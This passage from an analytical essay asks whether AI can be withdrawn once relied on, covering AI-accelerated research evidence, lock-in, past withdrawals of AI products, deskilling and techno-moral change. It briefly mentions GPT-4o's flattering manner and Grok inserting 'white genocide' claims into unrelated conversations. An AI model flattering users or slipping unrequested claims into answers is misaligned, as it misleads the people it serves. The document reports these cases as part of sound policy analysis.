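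An industry can also use its money to shape the policies that determine its future income. American railway companies received large grants of public land in the nineteenth century, and power companies obtained local monopolies. Lobbying totals alone don't show that AI has this loop, because the money must also change policy, and the new policy must bring in more money. Control over evidence is a better-documented source of influence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, but it also means that governments have to make rules about a process they can see only in part.

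### AI that speeds up AI research

Railways carried the iron and coal for building more railways, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Schieferdecker nevertheless sees a break with earlier digital technology, because digital systems increasingly develop other digital systems. The break would be greater in research, which is the best candidate for a new kind of self-reinforcing loop. Earlier machines made particular inputs cheaper and left people to make the discoveries, whereas AI could do much of the work of discovering how to improve AI.

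Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the percentage gain at each stage from a 1 percent gain in the stage before. One trip round the loop then multiplies an initial gain by

*r* = *a* × *b* × *c*.

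If *a* = 2, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, then *r* is 0.5. An initial improvement of 1 percent leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2 percent, twice the initial improvement. If *b* were 0.6, *r* would be 1.2 and each round would add more than the one before, even if computing power stayed the same. The value of *b* depends on how much researchers can achieve without more chips. If they already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test, extra labour adds little.

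Evidence on the first stage is plentiful but hard to combine. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa 2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower figure for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it says was about 1.4 times as fast with AI at the start of 2026 and later about 1.6 times as fast.

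METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that provides firmer evidence on a narrower point. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had some AI help and worked on a problem somebody else had chosen, so the experiment can't show how much faster AI makes research as a whole.

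Overall progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and METR guesses that AI caused most of the increase. Growth in the computing power used for training didn't speed up over the same period. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most pessimistic view of the second stage, which holds that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He now considers self-accelerating progress more likely than he did before, though "far from inevitable".

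nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the change at Anthropic. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it, and the usual explanation is that it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If AI assistance had added a further speed-up, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have accelerated twice. Instead, each company had one doubling.

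Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to this explanation. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, and the exception was a test whose format recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. A new training method can speed up progress once without making the next speedup any easier, so faster progress alone doesn't establish a self-sustaining loop.

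### How well AI chooses experiments

Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment separately from coding. The model under test described experiments but couldn't write the code for them. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported the results, and the first model then chose what to try next.

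The study gave 20 models six attempts at each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding model and computing budget. The study compared the models' results with the best human attempt on each problem.

The main measure is how much less computing a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. In a year, the multiplier grows by a factor of about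 1.8 at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one.

Measured against the experts, the final scores doubled about every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. The two results are compatible because progress on a research problem often slows towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that reaches the same final score in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but it may improve only slightly on that score in its remaining time. TasteVal is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up known kinds of progress than that it takes research further.

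Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined published methods and some modified them, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so the lack of new components may partly reflect the small problems and limited computing. Real research often has no clear score, and when the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved. The sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

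The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, and other studies suggest that AI is weaker at this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with work that scientists in the same fields later published. The proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. David Owen of Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a test called InnovationEval, and his early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is that it cannot.

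Jaffe and Sherburn used an existing forecasting model to estimate what would happen if the three-month doubling continued and applied to research at the leading companies. The chance that better choice of experiments alone would make progress self-accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The trend may not apply to the leading companies because TasteVal's problems have fast, reliable scores and run on a single chip, while those companies run many experiments at once on a far larger scale.

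### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki's figures measure what came out of OpenAI's research. They record pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

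*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

AI speeding up its own development could produce this graph, but so could other causes. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to expand pretraining for two years. Its president described the model it developed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have applied a backlog of human discoveries while also starting to use spare computing power. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, an average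 of 0.04 a year. If a backlog caused the sudden drop, that average is a better guide to future progress than the recent rate.

The measure also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of material, and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

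Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. The reverse may be happening now. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tried in a December note to explain why loss has departed from its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability have not.

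Neither TasteVal nor the loss figures measure *r*, because TasteVal measures one skill used in research and loss measures one result of it. Linking them would require knowing how much of the fall in loss came from AI's work, and OpenAI's graph doesn't separate that from the effects of hiring, computing power or human ideas. On current evidence, AI probably speeds up AI research substantially, but nobody has shown that the effect can sustain itself.

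### How AI compares with earlier technologies

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all four technologies in the same way.

| Loop | Railways | Electricity | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use yields data for a better product | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| Revenue pays for more capacity | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, with high costs |
| Skills and routines assume the technology | Strong | Strong | Strong | Growing |
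| Rivalry punishes restraint | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Industry money shapes policy | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Plausible, not measured |
| The technology speeds up research on itself | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong, perhaps self-sustaining |

AI has every loop that helped the earlier technologies spread, but most of them don't look clearly stronger in AI's case. The case that AI is exceptional depends mainly on the last row, but faster research makes AI harder to give up only if people use the improvements and reorganise their work around them.

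### Changing provider without leaving AI

Some evidence suggests that AI is less prone to lock-in than earlier technologies, because customers change models quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces estimates from Ramp, a business credit card issuer with billing data from 70,000 firms. Opus 4.8 received 44 percent of the July 2026 spending on the ten Anthropic models listed. The three 4.5-generation models, all under a year old, together received less than 5 percent. Opus 5 received almost 6 percent, although Anthropic released it only on 24 July.

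Most of these moves were between models from the same company. The growth rates Todd reports are evidence of competition between companies. If one company's revenue grows tenfold a year and its rival's grows 3.5-fold, the first can catch up from a quarter of the rival's revenue in about sixteen months. New customers could account for much of that growth, so these rates don't show how many existing customers switched. But they do show that an early lead in sales is much less secure than in Arthur's model.

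Open-weight models further weaken any single provider's position, because customers can run a copy without the developer's permission. Todd thinks fierce competition from these models keeps prices low. Lower prices also give more firms a reason to use AI, so competition that protects customers from one supplier can increase their reliance on AI as a whole.

AI can also make older technologies easier to replace. Many organisations keep outdated software because rewriting it would cost too much. Suppose an old system costs a firm an extra $1 million a year, and replacing it would cost $10 million. The replacement would take ten years to pay for itself, and few managers would approve it. If AI agents cut the replacement cost to $2 million, that would fall to two years. Schieferdecker describes agents that can already analyse requirements, change code, run tests and respond to the results, which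 are the main steps in replacing such a system.

The savings may be smaller than they appear, because software can pass its tests and still be unsuitable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard set of tests, and found that the people responsible for the software would have rejected about half. Models have improved since then, but old payroll and air traffic systems often have rules that nobody wrote down, and tests will miss any that have been forgotten.

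AI can migrate software far more cheaply than the railways Puffert studied could convert their track. This makes older products, and even rival AI products, easier to leave. But migration by AI may also leave a firm with software that only AI agents have ever understood, making the firm more dependent on AI even as it leaves its old supplier.

### What measurement would settle the question

An experiment to test whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration would have to hold computing power fixed. Researchers could give similar teams the same number of chips and randomly assign each team current AI, year-old AI or no AI agents. The teams would choose their own problems, and an independent group would measure how much their discoveries improved a newly trained model. Repeating the experiment with each generation of AI would show whether equal improvements were taking less and less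 time. METR's pilot used random assignment, and TasteVal judged experiments by their results, but neither let participants choose the problem. Such a study would be expensive, and its results might be confidential for the same reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions.

Lock-in needs a different test, such as paying a sample of firms to use another AI provider for a month and, later, to work without any AI for a month. The payments they demanded and the work they failed to complete would show how much they depended on their provider and on AI in general. If dependence on individual providers fell from year to year while dependence on AI rose, AI would be becoming entrenched in a market that looked competitive. Firms would have to go through with the trial, because managers who have never worked without AI may badly misjudge the effects of losing it.

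## Can AI be withdrawn once people and institutions rely on it?

Governments have withdrawn older technologies that millions of people relied on, and since 2023 governments and companies have also withdrawn several AI products. Nobody has yet run an experiment paying a sample of firms to work without AI for a month.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes. Lead ruins a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for older cars until the United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The withdrawal took almost fifty years, even though drivers could keep their cars and use the same filling stations.

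Refrigerators and spray cans once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production. A small number of companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. In 2018, scientists used air samples to show that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

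Some countries have also given up nuclear power. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear reactors in 2010 and closed the last three in April 2023. Other power stations supplied the same grid, so Germany closed its reactors without giving up electricity itself, which no country has tried to do.

### Technologies that people held back

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of three case studies by the research group AI Impacts, covers nuclear power and two technologies that never came into wide use. One is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research on it. The other is the human challenge trial, in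 which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. The group's list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that 100,000 to a million people died because the trials weren't used.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives many more examples. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they easily forget weapons that nobody built.

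These cases are good evidence that states and companies sometimes pass up a large advantage. They are weaker evidence about withdrawal, because the technologies were still plans or experiments and few people depended on them. Leaded petrol, CFCs and nuclear power are closer comparisons for AI in 2026.

### What made restraint possible, and whether AI is similar

Several conditions helped in the earlier cases. A single AI model meets more of them than AI as a whole does:

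| Condition | Earlier example | One AI model | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good substitute | Unleaded petrol | Usually a rival model | Human work, where skilled people remain |
| Few producers | CFCs | One developer, unless it has published the model | Few leading developers, but many others can run models |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear reactors | Hard to tell from other computing | Data centres are visible, but what they run is not |
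| Strong norms against use | Human challenge trials | Possible after a scandal | Weak, since AI is already in everyday use |
| Benefits that no one actor could capture | Geoengineering | The developer earns the revenue | Developers and users both gain |

To enforce a ban, inspectors must be able to find violations. AI Impacts points out that anyone building a nuclear plant in the United States would attract attention early, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look like one updating a search engine. Air samples could reveal secret CFC production from thousands of kilometres away, but running a model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

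Norms worked in medicine because they supported rules with clear boundaries. AI Impacts suspects that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers, it would have lost its standing in the profession and might not have survived. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. Officials who oversee AI might face the same incentive. But AI is much harder to define than a medical trial, and many researchers have already built their careers on it.

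The last condition may matter most. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for, whereas an AI company can charge for its product and a firm that uses AI to cut costs keeps the savings. AI Impacts says the main reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who would have gained. If no company stood to make much money from geoengineering, its absence is weak evidence that people can resist a profitable technology.

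Restraint is also easier if it starts early. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from around 1970. If each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a plant by 20 percent, three doublings would roughly halve it. A country that stopped after the first doubling would be giving up a technology that was still expensive, and few people would miss it. Arthur's increasing returns therefore favour restraint when it comes early, but AI has passed that stage. Maas also observes that states found it easier to abandon projects that would earn nothing until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell each improved model.

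### Withdrawals of AI since 2023

| Product or use | What people could still use | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Other AI tools | About four weeks | Restored with new privacy terms |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-5 | About a day | Restored for paying customers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Newer models | No end date | Held |
| Claude in US defence systems, 2026 | Models from other companies | About seven months to remove | Complete by October |
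| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Older Anthropic models and rivals | Under three weeks | Restored |
| Student use in New York and Los Angeles schools, September 2026 | AI outside school | Recent | Too early to tell |

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI collected personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly and, DW reported, let users opt out of some of it. The regulator won better terms by removing the product for a month, which is a small example of successful embedding.

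The ban also gave economists a natural experiment, because programmers in Italy all lost ChatGPT on the same day while those in neighbouring countries kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an early draft by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. They replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, and no longer found the large drop. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two days, and the quality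 of their work rose.

A longer study of the same ban, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found instead that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by activities such as submitting code and starting projects. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. It also found that ChatGPT helped less experienced developers most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that such developers were more productive without it. Four days may be too short to detect a loss that builds up over a project, so the longer study is probably the better guide to the average effect. Neither study measured how valuable the code was.

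Even a fall of 6.4 percent is modest, but ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The ban also affected people outside programming. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes research that found the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares widened during the ban, especially for companies that few professional analysts followed. Small investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to make sense of these companies.

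Many users became attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a warm and sometimes flattering manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers protested. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style.

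OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, although that would still be 800,000 people in a service with 800 million users. OpenAI had also used the extra six months to improve the replacement. The withdrawal was still incomplete, because software developers could go on using GPT-4o through a separate service.

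On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models, the United States government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the country and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Officials feared that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards, while Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. The government relaxed the order at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release.

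A government can therefore make a company switch off a leading model at very short notice. But few customers could have rebuilt their work around a model in three days, and Anthropic's older models kept running.

**Claude in the US military.** Removing Claude from American defence systems is the best test so far of withdrawing AI from an institution that relied on it. Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, where staff used it to sort intelligence and help identify targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out around the start of March 2026.

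In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to the defence contractor Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. But staff had learned which of Claude's answers to check, and a new model would make different mistakes. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which supports intelligence work and targeting. Some staff delayed the change because they expected the dispute to end. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

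The Pentagon finished sooner than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge, as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The rest missed the deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting, says that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, before stopping completely. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that an appeals court had upheld the designation on 25 September.

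Michael said that some users liked ChatGPT better than Claude, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to describe the change as a success. The work went mostly to other AI models, and Michael's main lesson was that the Pentagon should have several suppliers. The military became less dependent on one company but encouraged its staff to depend more on AI. Another official told Vincent that he does not accept work from staff unless they have run it through AI at least once.

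School restrictions on AI are unusual because students who stop using it have to do the work themselves. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week) reports that the two largest US school districts announced restrictions in September 2026. New York City's ban covers student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. New York had blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, but lifted the block after about four months. The new rules have a better chance of lasting if teachers change the work they set, since schools can't stop students from using AI at home. Most teachers began teaching before ChatGPT existed, so schools still know how to manage without it.

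### Why nobody can recall a published model

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening because its customers only sent requests to computers that Anthropic controlled or could have switched off. The developer of an open-weight model cannot disable downloaded copies, because people run them on their own machines. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

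In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the model's files on a file-sharing network within about two weeks. Meta could ask websites to remove them but had no way to delete private copies.

Even a recall that destroyed almost every copy of an AI model would fail if the remaining owners kept sharing it. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and the authorities destroy 99.9 percent of them. Ten copies remain, and if every owner gives a copy to one new person in each round, there are over 10,000 again after ten rounds. CFCs were easier to eliminate because stocks ran out and old refrigerators broke down, so people had to keep making more, whereas a model file doesn't wear out with use.

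A government could still greatly reduce the use of an open-weight model by ordering websites to stop hosting the files and forbidding companies to use them. Most companies would probably obey. Large models also need expensive chips, which are easier to trace than files. Such a ban would be least effective against criminals and hostile states, although their use of the model may be the reason for the ban.

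The same permanence protects users if a supplier cuts off access. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, the people who protested its withdrawal could have kept using it. Similarly, a hospital that ran its own copy of a model would not lose it in a political dispute.

### Does the human alternative survive?

Replacing AI with people, rather than with another AI model, requires people who can still do the work. The best-known evidence on whether they can comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

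Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting such growths in late 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, they used it for some patients and worked without it for others. The study compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after:

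| | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every thousand. The paper suggests that doctors who get used to AI's help may become less attentive without it.

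The last row of the table shows that even doctors who had AI's help found fewer adenomas than they had before the tool arrived. A loss of skill doesn't easily explain that drop. The mix of patients or something else may have changed, and the doctors may have been more rushed, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Because the centres didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it for three months, the study can't separate these causes. It makes a loss of skill plausible but probably overstates its size. It also doesn't establish whether a few weeks of practice would bring the skill back.

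Newer experiments used random assignment and tested whether people learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50 percent on average, against 67 percent for those without it. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write everything.

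Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found a similar pattern among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely eliminated the drop in exam scores.

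Bonabi and colleagues found that developers took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages when they lost ChatGPT during Italy's ban. This seems to contradict the experiments, but the study counted a language as a new skill when a developer began to use it in projects, and someone can write working code in a new language with AI's help and still be unable to write it alone. AI may therefore help people do more kinds of work while leaving them less able to continue if it is withdrawn.

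A profession can also lose capacity because its members leave. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The industry is still growing in some places, such as the Philippines, where the industry association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

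On these figures, the workforce is still almost 95 percent of its peak size, so employers would have to increase today's staff by only about 5.6 percent to return to the peak. Many of those who left have kept related skills. Employers may need to hire more people than this, because chatbots may now be answering questions that nobody used to ask a call centre, and customers would expect staff to answer those as well.

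At least one company has partly reversed its shift to AI. The Swedish payments firm Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that the firm's focus on cutting costs had reduced quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. It could do this because customer service workers were easy to find and quick to train. Rehiring would have been much harder if the workers had been colonoscopists, who take years to train.

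### From one product to a whole economy

Every withdrawal of an AI product since 2023 left other AI products available, so users mostly just had to change supplier. Even the Pentagon, with its slow security reviews, needed only about seven months to switch. These cases suggest that lock-in to a particular product is fairly weak. But they reveal little about how an economy would cope without AI, just as Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors reveals little about life without electricity.

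A short withdrawal can make a lasting one look easier or harder than it would be. People who expect a tool to return may put off difficult work until it does, so a month's output can look almost normal. But a sudden ban catches people unprepared, and its first few days may be much worse than a planned withdrawal would be. Italy's ban also came so early that few firms had reorganised their work around AI. A similar ban today would probably disrupt work more, because AI can now do much more of a programmer's job.

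AI would also be harder to withdraw from every firm at once than from a single firm. Suppose AI in a typical firm does work that would otherwise take 20 extra people for every 100 staff. One firm that gave up AI could hire those workers from elsewhere, but if every firm gave it up at once, they would all be competing for the same people. With unemployment at 4 percent, there would be only about 4 available workers for every 100 already employed, and many of them would have the wrong skills. Most of the work would go undone unless people worked longer hours or left less important jobs to do it.

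A gradual withdrawal would be easier, as it was with leaded petrol. If training and job changes could add the equivalent of 2 workers per 100 each year, people could take over all of AI's work in this example in ten years, provided that work didn't grow. If it grew by the same amount each year, the gap would never close. A society that wanted to keep withdrawal possible would therefore have to limit the growth of its dependence on AI first, and keep training people for work that AI could already do more cheaply.

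## Does AI fix moral views in place or change them?

A society that kept enough skilled people to manage without AI could still stay on a bad course if its members saw nothing wrong with that course. Technology has often changed moral views about what is wrong. People have worried about such changes since at least Plato, whose Socrates complains that writing weakens memory and gives the masses access to knowledge meant only for their natural rulers. AI also raises the opposite worry, that a technology trained on existing opinions could keep them as they are.

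### How earlier technologies changed morals

In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra distinguishes morality from ethics. Morality consists mostly of norms that people follow without thinking, such as the ban on murder. Ethics is the deliberate discussion that begins when a norm stops working smoothly. New technology often starts such a discussion, which may end in a new norm that people again follow without thinking. Philosophers call this process techno-moral change.

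A technology can change morals by changing what people know. After X-rays and computers helped link smoking with cancer, offering a guest a cigarette no longer counted as good manners. Technology can also give people choices about things once left to chance. Parents once had to accept a child's inherited disease as fate, but now that doctors can test embryos, parents have to decide whether to use the test, and other people may hold them responsible for the decision.

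Some moral changes also require a new concept. Mechanical ventilators kept bodies alive after the brain had stopped working, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* uses "brain death" to illustrate how the concepts people apply to a technology affect its moral consequences.

The contraceptive pill is the standard example of techno-moral change. Before it reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, the prevailing view there was that people should have sex only within marriage and only to have children. Swierstra argues that a norm needs a credible penalty as well as persuasion, and unwanted pregnancy had been the main penalty for breaking this one. The pill removed most of that risk. More people then broke the norm, those who already doubted it could say so more safely, and its defenders had to argue for something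 they had taken for granted.

The pill didn't bring about this change alone. Condoms had existed for centuries, and some Dutch people's attitudes had begun to shift before the pill arrived. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) points out that the campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation helped to fund the research behind the pill because she wanted women to control their fertility. The paper also shows that opinion moved slowly. In the early 1970s, 29 percent of Americans thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s, some fifty years after the pill came into use, 55 percent did.

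Technology can also help an old norm survive. Swierstra describes a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride appear to be a virgin on her wedding night. The capsule protects her from punishment, but it also makes her husband's family think she obeyed the norm. The contraceptive pill changed public morality partly because people came to openly defend what it let them do. If people use a technology only to break a norm in secret, the norm may last longer.

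### Why AI might preserve present views

Unlike the pill, AI can answer moral questions. Its answers come from a model trained on text people had already written. A model trained only on text from 1950 would probably have described many of today's common views on sex and marriage as eccentric. Newer text gradually enters the training data, but some of it now comes from AI or from people who have consulted AI.

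A few companies also decide how the most widely used models should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. These documents could hold a set of values steady across many millions of conversations, but the companies could just as easily rewrite them and change those values suddenly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place, but a small change in a model's moral advice would be much harder to notice.

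An assistant could also slow moral change by learning one user's values too well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), models this mathematically. Each user has values *V*, the assistant has an estimate *M* of those values, and *E* is the set of values that would best suit current conditions. At each step, experience pulls the user's values towards *E* with strength *w*, and the assistant pulls them towards *M* with strength *α*. The assistant also updates *M* at rate *λ*. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends.

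Suppose conditions change steadily by an amount *v* each year, and leave out the friends and the random exploration. The equations then settle into a constant lag:

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*).

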